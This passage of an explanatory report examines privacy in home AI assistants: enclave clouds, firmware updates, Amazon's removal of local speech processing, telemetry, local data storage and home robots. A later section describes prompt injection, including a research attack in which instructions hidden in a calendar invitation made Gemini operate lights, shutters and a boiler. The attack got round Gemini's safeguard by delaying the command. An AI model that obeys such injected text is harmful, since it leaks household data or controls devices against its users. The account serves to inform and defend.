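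Apple has a similar power over its system. It designs the chips in its servers, approves all the software and writes the iPhone code that checks the servers. The public log makes that power harder to use secretly, because iPhones would not use an altered server program unless it appeared in the log. Apple could get around this by also changing the phone's checks, but researchers can examine iPhones, and the change might affect a great many of them.

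### Why the server can't work on encrypted data

In theory, a server could answer a request without being able to read it. One method, fully homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the user can decrypt. Users would then not have to trust the server's owner or its chips to keep their data secret.

Another method, multi-party computation, splits the data between several companies. Suppose a home assistant wants to double a secret temperature of 21 degrees. It splits 21 into two random-looking parts, 50 and −29, and sends one to each of two companies. The companies double their parts to 100 and −58, and the assistant adds the results to get 42, without either company learning the temperature. Multiplying two secret numbers is harder because the companies have to exchange messages at each step, and a language model also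 needs operations that are harder still.

Anderson and colleagues write that these methods can handle simple jobs, such as producing a digital signature, but that modern AI needs millions to billions of times more computation. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so a 100-token answer takes about 1.6 trillion. If encryption made each of those operations 10,000 times slower, an answer that now takes five seconds would take about 14 hours.

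Faster methods and specialised chips may narrow the gap, and a small program such as a wake-word detector would be much easier to handle than a language model. For now, any practical cloud assistant has to process readable text, so somebody has to trust the company that makes the hardware.

### A device, an enclave cloud and an ordinary cloud

The table assumes that each system works as its maker describes. The legal rows cover what a company or household could hand over rather than what a court could order, because courts' powers differ between countries.

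| | Device at home | Enclave cloud | Ordinary cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The device's maker and the people who can get at the device | The provider as an organisation, and the chip makers | The provider, and every employee or contractor with access |
| What an outsider can verify | Much of what leaves the home, within the limits of traffic tests | Which software the servers run, if the provider publishes it | Very little, apart from what the provider lets auditors see |
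| What a court could obtain about past requests | Any logs on the device | Technical details, such as the time and size of a request | Stored recordings and transcripts |
| What a court could obtain about future requests | Nothing from the provider, unless it alters the device | The contents, if the provider alters the system, perhaps visibly | The contents as they arrive |

A cloud that uses secure enclaves protects data from curious staff and ordinary data thieves almost as well as a device does. It should also be more secure than a neglected home server. It falls furthest short of a device for people who worry about the provider itself, or about a government that could pressure the provider.

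### Which home products use these clouds

Among the main home assistants, only Apple's clearly uses an enclave cloud. Siri AI sends requests to Private Cloud Compute from HomeView, and from the phone or tablet that supports a HomePod mini 2. Some of the hardest requests presumably go on to Google's data centres. Searches and requests to the older Siri go to Apple's ordinary servers, without the enclave's protection.

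Google's launch announcement for Private AI Compute named only two features, both on Pixel phones. Magic Cue offers suggestions based on what the user is doing, and Recorder summarises transcripts. Pixel owners can see in their phone's network log when it has contacted the service. Google doesn't appear to have moved Gemini for Home to the service, since storing transcripts and training on them would be impossible in a system that discards each request and hides it from Google. Google's data centres may therefore protect a question asked through Apple's display better than the same question asked through Google's own speaker.

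Alexa+ is an ordinary cloud assistant, and what Amazon says it stores and reviews doesn't fit an enclave design. If a Home Assistant owner chooses a cloud model, the protection depends on that model's provider, and a standard connection to a commercial model usually includes no attestation for the home server to check.

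## What can the maker change after the device is sold?

The maker of a smart speaker or hub can replace its software over the internet, so a device that keeps requests at home now may stop doing so after an update. Amazon says its devices install updates automatically whenever they are online, and that these updates include new features as well as performance improvements. An iPhone won't send a request to Private Cloud Compute unless the server's software is on Apple's public list, but most households have no similar protection against changes to their own speaker or hub.

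Makers use an update channel to change a device after it is sold. The channel is mainly for fixing security flaws, but *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021) notes that it also lets makers change settings and add functions.

### How an update reaches the device

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has set out how this should work. Its draft IETF's *A Firmware Update Architecture for IoT* (2020) calls for devices to be able to confirm who wrote an update and that nobody else has altered it. A typical update goes like this:

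1. The maker builds the new software and calculates its fingerprint.
2. It writes a manifest, a short document that describes the update. Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, specify what this has to contain.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a number that it keeps secret.
4. The device checks the signature with the matching public key, which the maker built into it at the factory.
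5. The device calculates the fingerprint of the software it has received. If this matches the manifest, it installs the software and restarts.

The signature can work like the one on Apple's single-use passes, except that the maker sees what it is signing. If a criminal altered the software, the software's fingerprint would no longer match the one in the manifest, and the criminal couldn't sign a new manifest without the maker's private key.

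The signature proves who approved the software, but not what it does. A version that fixes a security flaw and a version that uploads every transcript would both pass the check.

| What the update changes | Example | What the household might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A smaller model replaces the old one to free memory | More mistakes, and more requests sent to the cloud |
| Routing rule | The assistant uses the cloud whenever it is slightly unsure | Somewhat better answers |
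| Settings | The switch for local processing disappears | A missing switch, or an email |
| Telemetry | The device starts reporting the subject of each request | Probably nothing |

The maker can change how many requests leave the house by changing one number in the routing rule. Suppose a hybrid assistant scores its confidence in each answer and sends the request to the cloud if the score is below 60%. In a household that makes 30 requests a day, that might be 5% of them, or about 550 a year. If the maker raises the limit to 80% and the share rises to 20%, about 2,200 requests a year go to the cloud. (The percentages are invented.) The maker might not need new software for this, because many devices regularly download settings from their maker's servers.

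A promise of local processing therefore depends on whoever holds the signing key. The maker usually holds it, but a company that buys the maker gets the key, and a thief may be able to use it. In 2018, attackers broke into the update system of the computer maker ASUS and sent customers a program with a hidden back door, signed with ASUS's certificates. The security company Kaspersky found the program on more than 57,000 of its own users' computers.

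Governments may also want to use the key. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of one iPhone. The FBI needed Apple because the phone would run only software signed by Apple. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on whether the government could demand this.

### How Amazon ended local speech recognition

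Amazon's withdrawal of the Echo setting Do Not Send Voice Recordings is the clearest example of a maker removing local processing. Amazon introduced the setting in 2021, according to SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device*. With it on, the Echo recognised speech itself and then deleted the recording. Local speech recognition took years to engineer. Amazon Science's *On-device speech processing makes Alexa faster, lower-bandwidth* explains that the speech models had to shrink to less than 1% of the space they occupied in the cloud and share the speaker's hardware with jobs such as playing music.

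The setting kept the sound of people's voices, including their accents and moods, in the house, but the Echo still sent their words to Amazon. It sent them as a lattice, a map of the most likely wordings and their probabilities, and a larger model on Amazon's servers chose between them. If someone mumbled "Remind me about the clinic", Amazon might have received both "clinic" and "picnic". PhoneArena's headline, *Amazon finally makes your talks with Alexa completely private*, therefore overstated the protection.

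There were exceptions even for sound. According to Amazon's help text, quoted in *Alexa Removing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature*, Alexa would still send audio for calls, messages and announcements, for teaching it to recognise a person's voice, and for a home-security feature called Alexa Guard.

Only customers in the United States whose devices were set to English could use the setting. News reports such as SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* listed three models, the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15. Amazon's help text listed the same two Echo Show displays, but the third model was the fourth-generation Echo, a larger speaker than the Dot. The help text is probably right, because it also said an Echo Dot could use the setting by sending its audio over the home network to one of those three devices,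 which would do the speech recognition.

On 14 March 2025, Amazon emailed customers who had the setting turned on to tell them the setting would end on 28 March (Consumer Action Taskforce, *Amazon Echo changes terms of voice usage*, 2025). Amazon said this was because it was expanding Alexa with generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud" (email reproduced in Boing Boing, *No more opting out of Alexa getting your voice recordings for AI*, 2025).

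Customers who did nothing were moved automatically to another setting, Don't Save Recordings, in which the Echo sends each recording to Amazon and Amazon deletes it after processing the request. Jackson (2025) reports in *Do You Hear What I Hear?* that Amazon would also delete these customers' existing recordings and disable voice ID, the feature that tells members of a household apart. These customers now have to trust Amazon to delete recordings that it never received before.

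Amazon's explanation is only partly convincing. Alexa+ needs a large model in the cloud, but a language model can work from text, and Alexa already used the cloud to interpret requests while the setting existed. The sound may still be useful, since TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests* suggests that Alexa+ might use a person's tone of voice to work out what they mean. Maintaining a second speech system for a few customers also costs money. But neither reason shows that people content with the older Alexa had to give up local speech recognition.

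Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of customers used the setting. The change therefore affected few people, but the low figure is weak evidence that people didn't want the protection, because most Echo models couldn't offer it by themselves, customers outside the United States couldn't use it, and those who could had to find it in the settings.

Amazon doesn't appear to have reversed the decision. Amazon (2026) announced a new Echo Dot on 28 October with an on-device AI processor that helps it filter out background noise and detect conversation better. In the announcement, Amazon mentioned no option to process requests locally, and it still tells customers that recordings of their requests go to its cloud. Some Echo owners have also reported receiving messages that Amazon will move them to Alexa+ automatically, according to VICE's *Amazon Is Annoying Its User Base With Automatic Alexa+ Updates*.

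There also seems to be no prominent lawsuit about the removal itself. An older case, *Garner v. Amazon*, concerns accidental recordings. In April 2026, Judge Robert Lasnik dismissed the customers' class claims under Washington's consumer-protection law, partly because Amazon had told them that such recordings could happen. He let some unregistered users continue with individual wiretapping claims (Top Class Actions, 2026). The customers soon asked him to reinstate the class claims (Riley, 2026). A lawsuit over the removed setting might face a similar difficulty, since Amazon announced the change in advance.

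### When updates stop

A household could avoid unwanted changes by never updating its devices, but their security flaws would then go unfixed. In May 2023, the security company Sternum described a flaw in Belkin's Wemo Mini Smart Plug V2. The plug's app limited names to 30 characters, but the plug didn't enforce the limit. Someone who bypassed the app and sent a longer name could overwrite part of the plug's memory and possibly take control of the plug. Belkin told Sternum that the plug had reached the end of its life and the flaw would not be fixed. Anyone who kept using the plug had a known weakness on the same network as their other devices, perhaps including a home server that stores transcripts.

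Amazon promises security updates for an Echo for at least four years after a customer buys it new from Amazon. Some governments now regulate these support periods. A speaker can easily last longer than four years. Once support ends, nobody is obliged to fix flaws that researchers find, though the speaker doesn't immediately become insecure.

If a maker closes, its customers can lose features as well as updates. Insteon, an American company that sold smart lights, switches and hubs, turned off its servers without warning in April 2022. Its app stopped working, as did control through Alexa and Google Assistant. Wall switches still worked, and people who had connected their hubs to Home Assistant could keep controlling their devices over the home network. A group of customers bought the business that June and restored the servers, but customers of a failed company can't count on such a rescue.

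A hub with its own language model can still turn on the lights after its maker goes out of business. But local processing also makes security support more important, because the hub may hold years of household records and nobody would be left to sign a security fix. UGREEN's HomeAgent will have both this advantage and this risk when it reaches its first buyers.

### What makers learn from telemetry

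A maker whose assistant processes every request locally can't see what goes wrong, so it has a reason to collect telemetry, such as crash reports, response times, battery health or how often people use each feature. This data can be more personal than it sounds. An hourly count of requests shows when people are awake, and a crash report may include a copy of part of the device's memory, which might still contain the last request.

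Opting out of telemetry doesn't always stop it. In *Mobile Handset Privacy* (2021), Leith measured what iPhones and Android phones sent to Apple and Google. Idle phones contacted the companies every four and a half minutes on average, and both kinds sent telemetry even after the user opted out. Google replied that such communication helps keep phones secure, up to date and working properly. That may be true of much of it, but users can't easily separate the necessary messages from the others.

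Federated learning lets makers learn from devices without collecting the raw data. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. If three homes change one parameter by +0.06, −0.02 and +0.05, the maker applies the average, +0.03, and sends the updated model to all the devices. Google has used this method to improve how phones detect "Hey Google".

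Differential privacy adds random noise so that a result reveals little about any one household. Suppose a maker wants to know how many of 10,000 homes asked their assistant a medical question this week. Each device secretly flips a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the device sends the true answer. If it lands tails, the device flips again and sends "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.

If the true number is 2,000, about 1,500 of those homes will answer "yes", because each has a 75% chance of doing so. Of the other 8,000 homes, 25%, or about 2,000, will also answer "yes". The maker receives about 3,500 "yes" answers in total and can work backwards:

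(3,500 − 2,500) ÷ 0.5 = 2,000

The 2,500 is the number of "yes" answers expected from second coin flips alone, and the 0.5 is the chance that a device tells the truth after its first flip. The maker learns the total, but any household whose device answered "yes" can plausibly say that the answer came from a coin flip.

The privacy loss, written ε, measures this protection precisely. Changing one household's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e to the power ε, where e is about 2.718. In this example, a home that asked a medical question is three times as likely to answer "yes" as one that didn't, so ε is about 1.1. A "yes" still raises the maker's estimate of the chance that a home asked such a question from 20% to 43% (1,500 in 3,500).

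Repeated answers reveal much more. If a family asks a medical question every day for a month and its device flips new coins each day, the device will answer "yes" on about 22 or 23 days out of 30. In a home that never asks one, the device will answer "yes" on about seven or eight. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova, Bai and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem. Apple kept ε to 1 or 2 for each piece of data, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day. At 16, the factor is almost nine million, so the mathematical guarantee is very weak. Apple disputed the findings, which concern old software, but they show why a maker that advertises differential privacy should also publish ε and the period it covers.

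Federated learning can leak private data too. A language model stores a set of numbers for each token it knows, and training on a sentence may change those numbers only for the tokens in that sentence. If a device's update changes the numbers for "Sam" and "insulin", the maker can guess what somebody said. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song, De Cristofaro and Shmatikov, 2019) describes this problem. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed images and text by adjusting random data until it would have produced the same update as the real data. Their method works best when an update comes from only a few examples.

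Makers can make such attacks harder by combining many devices' updates before anyone sees them, limiting the size of each update, and adding noise, though too much noise makes the model worse. The maker also controls the model that the devices train. *Decepticons* (Fowl et al., 2022) shows that altered models can cause devices to reveal their text through their updates, even when the server combines updates from several users. A household that trusts federated learning is therefore also trusting the maker not to send it such a model.

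### Limiting the maker's power

Makers of household devices could publish a log of their software versions, as Apple does for its servers. Google already does this for the system software on its Pixel phones, but none of the main assistant makers appears to do it for its speakers. If a speaker installed only versions listed in the log, its maker couldn't secretly send one family a special version. Researchers could also compare each version with the last, though without the source code they might miss a small change to a routing rule.

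Giving everyone the same version doesn't entirely prevent targeting, because software can behave differently on different devices. The altered ASUS program went to a huge number of computers, but it looked for about 600 particular machines and attacked only those. Settings that a device downloads from a server could also target particular devices, so a useful log would have to cover them too. Trying a new version on 1% of homes first limits the damage from a mistake, so makers have a good reason not to update every device at once. They could choose those homes at random and still record the version publicly.

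Asking for consent would address changes like Amazon's more directly. The IETF's *A Firmware Update Architecture for IoT* (2021) expects computers and phones to take account of users' preferences and consent when scheduling updates, but calls automatic updates essential for fixing flaws in the many small devices that people rarely look at. A maker could meet both aims by installing security fixes automatically but asking before it sends new kinds of data out of the home. The choice would mean little unless people who refuse could keep the old arrangement and still receive security fixes. Makers would then have to maintain two versions, at least for a while, which small companies might struggle to afford.

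Amazon emailed people about a change but gave them no way to keep local speech recognition. Iqbal, who led the earlier experiment on Echo use and advertising, told WashU that the fundamental problem was a lack of transparency and that users should control how a company processes and deletes their data.

Open-source software lets outsiders inspect an assistant and continue developing it if its maker fails. Mycroft AI, which sold a smart speaker with open-source software, ran out of money in early 2023, and another company, Neon AI, provided software that kept the speaker useful. But if a speaker runs only software signed by its maker, the owner can read the published code but can't run a modified version on the device.

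Home Assistant gives owners much more control. They decide when to install most new versions and whether to report usage data to the project. If they use a downloaded model such as Qwen3 8B, it stays the same until they replace it, but they also become responsible for security.

The Home Assistant project handles some updates for its users. In March 2023, it disclosed a flaw in Supervisor, the program that manages many Home Assistant installations. The flaw had existed since 2017, could let an attacker bypass the login, and received the highest possible severity rating. Supervisor updates itself by default, so most affected homes received the fix without any action by their owners.

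## What can go wrong when the data never leaves the house?

Suppose the expectant couple from the earlier example set up a home server, block its outside connections and choose when to update it. Assistant companies no longer learn about the pregnancy. But the server may still store the clinic reminder, the question about heartburn and the times they lock the front door, and anyone who gets into it could read them all together.

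### What a local assistant remembers

An assistant is more useful if it remembers who Sam is and that he takes insulin, so makers have a reason to collect facts about a household, even if the facts stay on the device. In October 2026, the security researcher Dario Pasquini described a large collection of this kind in Eighth Rank's *Anatomy of Apple's Personal Knowledge Graph*. Every Mac since 2022 has come with two background programs that combine contacts, calendars, photos, messages, location and much else into a map of the owner's life.

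The map consists of short statements, such as "Anna works for the hospital". It includes the age of everyone in the owner's Family Sharing group and the emergency contact from the Health app. Separate tables record who appears with whom in photos, and who contacted whom, when and through which app, but not what they wrote. The software infers some statements and stores them with a confidence score. A lawyer in a divorce case might treat an inference about a relationship as more certain than its score justifies. The map also includes friends and relatives, most of whom don't know it exists.

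The Mac stores all this as plain text in 51 databases. A program can read them only if the owner has granted it Full Disk Access, a permission that backup and antivirus programs often request. Malware that tricks the owner into granting the same permission can read them too. It could also read the owner's emails and calendar, but the databases already show how everyone is connected, so an intruder doesn't have to work that out. Apple may be planning something similar for its assistant. *Apple May Be Teaching Siri AI to Remember People and Routines* (Quintet, 2026) reports that code in iOS 27.3 points to an unannounced personal memory for Siri AI.

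In 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that took a picture of the screen every few seconds so that people could search for things they had seen. Recall processed and stored everything on the PC. Before its release, researchers found that it kept the text from those pictures in an unencrypted database, and one of them published a tool to extract that text. Microsoft postponed the feature, encrypted the database, made Recall optional, and required users to prove their identity before opening it.

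### Theft, resale and seizure

Encrypting a hub is harder than encrypting a phone. A phone's key depends on a passcode that the owner types in, but a hub has to store its own key so that it can restart by itself after a power cut. A well-designed hub keeps the key in a security chip that releases it only to approved software. A cheap one may keep the key in an ordinary file next to the data, or not encrypt anything. In 2019, a researcher who goes by Limited Results cut open a LIFX smart bulb and found the home's Wi-Fi password in its memory in plain text.

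The owner of a home server faces the same choice between typing a password at every restart and letting the machine start by itself, with the risk that a burglar could read the disk.

Selling an old device can expose its owner's data without any break-in. Dennis Giese and Guevara Noubir of Northeastern University bought 86 used Echo Dots and reported in 2021 that the previous owners had not reset 61% of them. Even after a reset, the researchers could recover Wi-Fi passwords and login details from the memory chip. Flash memory wears out with use, so the chip spreads new data across different areas and often leaves old copies behind. An Echo Dot holds fairly little because Amazon keeps the requests on its servers, but a second-hand hub with a local model could hold years of transcripts. The usual remedy is to encrypt everything from the first day and have the reset destroy the key, so any leftover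 copies are unreadable.

Encryption also gives some protection if police seize the machine, but much less if it is switched on, because a running computer has the key in its memory. Deleting old data is more dependable. By default, Home Assistant deletes its detailed history of device states after ten days, so someone who took the couple's server would learn when they locked the door on the last ten nights instead of the whole year. The software keeps some statistics, such as temperatures and energy use, for much longer. Old backups can also contain data that the server has deleted, and saving them to a cloud drive sends that data out of the house.

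### Partners, children, guests and workers

None of these measures helps against someone who already has the password. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer, Minchala and colleagues spoke to 39 survivors of partner abuse and 50 professionals who work with survivors. The abusers they heard about seldom needed technical skill. Many owned the device, had set up the account, or could guess or demand the password, and then used the same screens and buttons as anyone else.

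Smart-home equipment lets an abuser control a home as well as watch it. The New York Times reported in 2018 on a woman whose air conditioner turned off without her touching it, and another whose front-door code changed every day. Moving the assistant from Amazon's servers to a computer in the house would not have helped either of them if the abuser ran that computer. It might have made things worse, because the administrator of a home server can read every log, restore deleted entries from a backup, and start saving recordings without telling anyone. The victim also has no company to ask to lock the account or provide records for a court.

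Even in homes without an abuser, one person usually has more control than the rest. Geeng and Roesner found in *Who's In Control?* (2019) that this tends to be whoever chose and installed the devices. The imbalance is larger when the other person is an employee. For *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes* (2022), Bernd, Abu-Salma, Choy and Frik interviewed 25 childcare workers in the United States about cameras in the homes where they worked. The workers' views often depended on what employers did with the footage, and the difference in power affected whether they felt able to set conditions. A local assistant gives a nanny no more say, because the data stays in the employer's home.

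Separate profiles can stop casual snooping, and HomeView, Apple's shared display, guards them more strictly than most products do. Miller (2026), in *Here's how HomeView's facial recognition works*, explains that the display doesn't have Face ID, the secure face scanner on iPhones. It recognises a person by face or voice only if their registered Apple device is on the home Wi-Fi and they have recently unlocked it. A photograph of a teenager's face is therefore not enough if the teenager's phone is at school. Chawake (2026), in *HomeView anti-spoofing gives face fakers just three strikes*, adds that the display reportedly locks a profile after three attempts with a fake face.

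IT之家's *全家共用一块屏幕，私人消息怎么办？* (2026) describes a journalist who was reading messages on a HomeView when his father came into the camera's view. The display hid the messages immediately and showed them again only once the journalist was alone. Apple says that HomeView fetches messages and calendars from the user's iPhone and doesn't store them permanently, so they disappear from the display when the phone leaves. A burglar who takes the display therefore gets much less data than one who takes a home server.

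The camera can't detect someone listening from the next room while Siri reads out a reply. A small child without a phone, or a grandparent with an old one, can't have a recognised profile. Apple told the writer John Gruber that it presumes the home is a safe place. That assumption is reasonable for keeping a brother out of his sister's calendar, but not for protecting someone from a violent partner who knows their passcode. Such a partner could already read everything on the phone, though, so HomeView adds little to what they can see.

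### When the assistant can send messages

An assistant that only answers questions can keep the user's data private on a well-secured machine, but one that acts on the user's behalf has to deal with other people and companies. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) points out that acting for the user also requires deep access to personal data. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued in June 2026 that this changes the privacy problem.

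In Cryptography Engineering's *The future of Siri*, Green accepts that systems such as Private Cloud Compute probably do stop the company that runs the model from reading the data. Green's objection is that the company is only one of the parties to worry about. Suppose an assistant has to arrange a business dinner for six. It reads the user's messages to find out when everyone is free and learns that one guest, Mike, is allergic to Sichuan pepper. The same messages reveal that Mike is having an affair. The assistant then needs to find a restaurant, and the data can get out in several ways:

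- The assistant may send a search company a long list of facts about the guests, because that is an efficient way to get a good answer. Whoever runs the search service can use those facts for advertising.
- A stranger may send an email or publish a web page with text that the model treats as an instruction, such as to forward private messages. This is prompt injection.
- The maker, or a government that can put pressure on the maker, may instruct the assistant to report certain things it finds.

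An assistant can leak private data to strangers when it has access to that data, reads content from outsiders and can send information out. The developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Encryption doesn't help, because the assistant itself decrypts the data and sends it.

Green wrote about assistants that rely on private clouds, but much of the argument also applies to a model running entirely in the home. A local model can write a careless search query as easily as a cloud model can, though its owner has the advantage of choosing the search service and limiting what the assistant may send to it. A local model is probably more vulnerable to prompt injection. Green notes that even the best models still fall for fairly simple attacks, and a small model that sometimes confuses the heater with the fan is unlikely to be better at telling its owner's instructions from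 a stranger's.

The danger of a reporting instruction depends on who writes the assistant's instructions. The owner writes them on a Home Assistant server with a downloaded model, but on a closed hub the maker writes them and can change them through an update. Green writes that the difference between a helpful assistant and a government spy is mainly a matter of prompting, and that applies to a closed hub even if the model runs entirely on the device.

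A household could remove the danger of leaks by cutting the assistant off from the internet, email and messages. The assistant could still control the lights and remember a clinic appointment, but it couldn't book a restaurant table. Blocking only outgoing messages is not enough in a house, because an attacker could still get the front door opened if the assistant can receive instructions from outside and control the lock.

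### The calendar invitation that opened the shutters

Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair demonstrated an attack of this kind on Google's Gemini in *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025). They hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation and sent it to the target. When the user asked Gemini about the week's events, it read the invitation too. In a Tel Aviv flat, the researchers got Gemini to turn off the lights, open the shutters and turn on the boiler.

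Gemini had some protection against acting immediately on outside text. The researchers got around it by making the hidden instruction wait for an ordinary later remark from the user, such as "thanks". Gemini was then responding to the user, so the command appeared to come from them.

The researchers reported the attack to Google in February 2025. Google added programs that look for hidden instructions, stricter handling of links, and more requests for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions. The researchers judged that such measures greatly reduce the risk. Google said it had seen no sign of anyone using the technique outside research.

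Asking the user to confirm an action is the easiest of Google's measures for the owner of a home server to copy. It works best if an ordinary program, rather than the language model, decides when to ask and describes the action. If the model writes the question, an attacker who controls the model can have it ask "Shall I go on?" without mentioning that it is about to unlock the door. It makes sense to ask only about locks, ovens, purchases and messages to new contacts, because a family that has to approve every lamp command will soon say yes without listening.

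Outsiders can also trigger an assistant through its microphone. In 2017, a Burger King television advert ended with a question that made Google Home speakers read out a description of the Whopper. Google soon stopped its speakers from responding to the advert. A local assistant with an open microphone also picks up sound from the television, so a tap on a phone is a safer way to confirm unlocking a door than a spoken "yes".

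Deleting old data limits the damage here too, since an assistant can't be tricked into forwarding a message that no longer exists. In another post, Green urges Apple to let iMessage users make conversations disappear after a set time, because messages otherwise stay on the phone until somebody deletes them.

### When constant listening becomes cheap

The time it takes to listen to recordings long protected people from much surveillance. Someone who hid a recorder in a kitchen had to spend 16 hours listening to a 16-hour day. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in 2023 that AI removes this limit because software can now summarise conversations. With a local model, the person spying also avoids cloud fees and a provider that might have noticed the spying or refused to help.

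Take two people who speak 15,000 words each between waking and going to bed. With compressed speech at 3 kilobytes a second and about six characters a word, their day comes to roughly this:

| What the device keeps or sends | Size |
|---|---|
| Recording of 16 hours | 173 megabytes |
| Transcript | 180 kilobytes |
| Summary of 50 words | 0.3 kilobytes |
| "They argued about money" | 0.02 kilobytes |

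A person would need about two hours to read the transcript, but a home computer with a good graphics card could process it in a minute or two. The maker of a device that sends only the last line could truthfully claim that the device never sends recordings, even though that line may be exactly what a jealous partner or an insurer wants to know.

The clip search in Apple's Home app works across several brands of supported camera at once, according to Parks Associates' *apple ai update targets cross brand video experiences*. This helps people find a missing parcel, but it also makes it easy to check when the nanny arrived each day. Morgan (2026), in *Your Apple HomeView could be used as a security camera*, reports that code suggests HomeView may also work as a security camera, though Apple hasn't announced this.

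### Should a device report what it finds?

In 2021, Apple planned to have iPhones check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would calculate a fingerprint of each photo and compare it with a list of fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations. The fingerprint would stay the same if somebody resized the picture. Apple would learn nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Its staff would then review the matches and report real cases.

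Apple enforced the threshold by splitting the key to a user's matched photos across the matches. Suppose the key is 7 and the threshold is two. The phone secretly picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 3x + 7, and attaches one point on the line to each match. The first match gives Apple the point (1, 10). Countless lines pass through that point, so the key could still be any number. The second match gives Apple (2, 13). Only one line passes through both points, so Apple can find where it crosses the axis and recover the key. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

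Supporters pointed out that the design exposed far less than ordinary cloud scanning, in which a company examines every picture on its servers. It could also have let Apple encrypt the rest of a user's photos so that even Apple couldn't read them. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, argued in 2022 that scanning on the device could protect children without giving up everyone's privacy. The harm they and child-safety groups want to prevent is severe, and encryption makes it harder to find.

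The best-known reply is *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and other security researchers. They objected that the phone would search private data without any suspicion of its owner, and that a government could demand additions to the list. Users couldn't check the list for such additions, since it contained only fingerprints. Within weeks of the announcement, other researchers used a version of the program they had found on existing devices to produce pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. Apple said this was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such fakes. It paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

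Scanning with a language model would be more flexible and harder to control. Apple's system could only find copies of pictures on a list, while a model that listens at home could look for anything someone can describe. One new sentence in its instructions would change the target.

The device would also have to judge new events, which leads to more mistakes. Suppose a speaker checks for signs of violence every minute of a 16-hour day and wrongly raises an alarm once in 10,000 checks. It would make about 350,000 checks a year and raise about 35 false alarms. Across a million homes, somebody would have to deal with 35 million false alarms a year, many of them caused by films. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce the number, but the speaker could then miss a real attack that set off only one.

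Even when the data stays in the house, much of the risk depends on who is told what the model has inferred. In late 2021, Apple introduced a feature that detects nude pictures in children's messages on the device, blurs them and offers the child help. Apple had also planned to notify the parents of children under 13, but dropped that part after critics warned that it could endanger children with abusive parents. Similarly, a fall detector that alerts a landlord is much more objectionable than one that calls a number its user has chosen, even if both run the same model.

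### Secure Exclaves on HomeView

HomeView watches and listens continuously to recognise people, and its Secure Exclaves are meant to stop it from recording them. In the post that Tsai quotes, Apple writes that such sensing "must never record audio or video". Pogorelec explains that a monitor with more authority than the main operating system prevents that system from reading the exclaves' memory. Apple also audits each route by which signals can leave. The face and voice models of enrolled people sit in a separate storage exclave, and the recognition exclave loads them when the display starts. Before releasing the full picture and sound for a video call, a controller turns on the indicator light itself and checks that it is bright enough to see.

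According to MacRumors' *Apple Explains How HomeView Keeps Camera Data Private* (2026), the exclaves can use the full power of the main processor, so Apple doesn't have to fit face recognition on a small security chip.

heise's *MacBook Neo* mentions advanced iPhone spyware that could turn on the camera and microphone without the status light, at least on the 2024 system software. HomeView's design should prevent malware from accessing the background stream or filming in secret, even if it takes over the main operating system.

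However, the light stays off during background sensing. Qureshi (2026) explains in *How Apple's HomeView Keeps Your Camera and Mic Data Private* that if the light were always on, people couldn't use it to tell when the display was really filming. But with the light off, a guest gets no sign that the camera is looking for familiar faces. The exclaves also protect only the raw data. Apple decides which conclusions may leave them, and it could add new ones in an update.

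*Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the summary of a forthcoming Black Hat talk by the security researcher Stefan Esser. According to the summary, Esser's team began with one bug in an exclave on older devices. An AI agent then kept finding more, until the team could run its own code inside exclaves on the newest devices and move from one exclave to another. The team was targeting the camera's indicator light, but the summary doesn't make clear whether they managed to film with the light off. It also doesn't mention HomeView.

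## Why are home robots a harder case?

HomeView can discard its background video almost at once because it only has to recognise who is in front of it. A robot that has to pick up a glass needs much more detail, such as where the glass stands, how full it is and whether a child is reaching for it. The robot also has to go wherever the glass is. Home robots therefore collect more than speakers and displays do, and their makers have stronger reasons to keep the recordings.

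### What a robot adds to a speaker

NEO is a humanoid robot from 1X, a company based in California. It is about 1.7 metres tall, weighs 30 kilograms, and costs $20,000 or $499 a month, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025). Its head holds two wide-angle 8.85-megapixel cameras, each taking 90 pictures a second, and microphones that can focus on sound from one direction. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) also describes touch sensors throughout its hands.

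With three bytes for each pixel, the two cameras produce this much data before compression:

2 × 8.85 million pixels × 90 pictures × 3 bytes ≈ 4.8 gigabytes a second

Ordinary compressed video needs about 5 megabits a second, or 2.25 gigabytes an hour, roughly 200 times as much as compressed speech. A household that logs its router's traffic could therefore spot a robot streaming video far more easily than a speaker sending transcripts, though it might still miss a robot uploading an occasional photograph.

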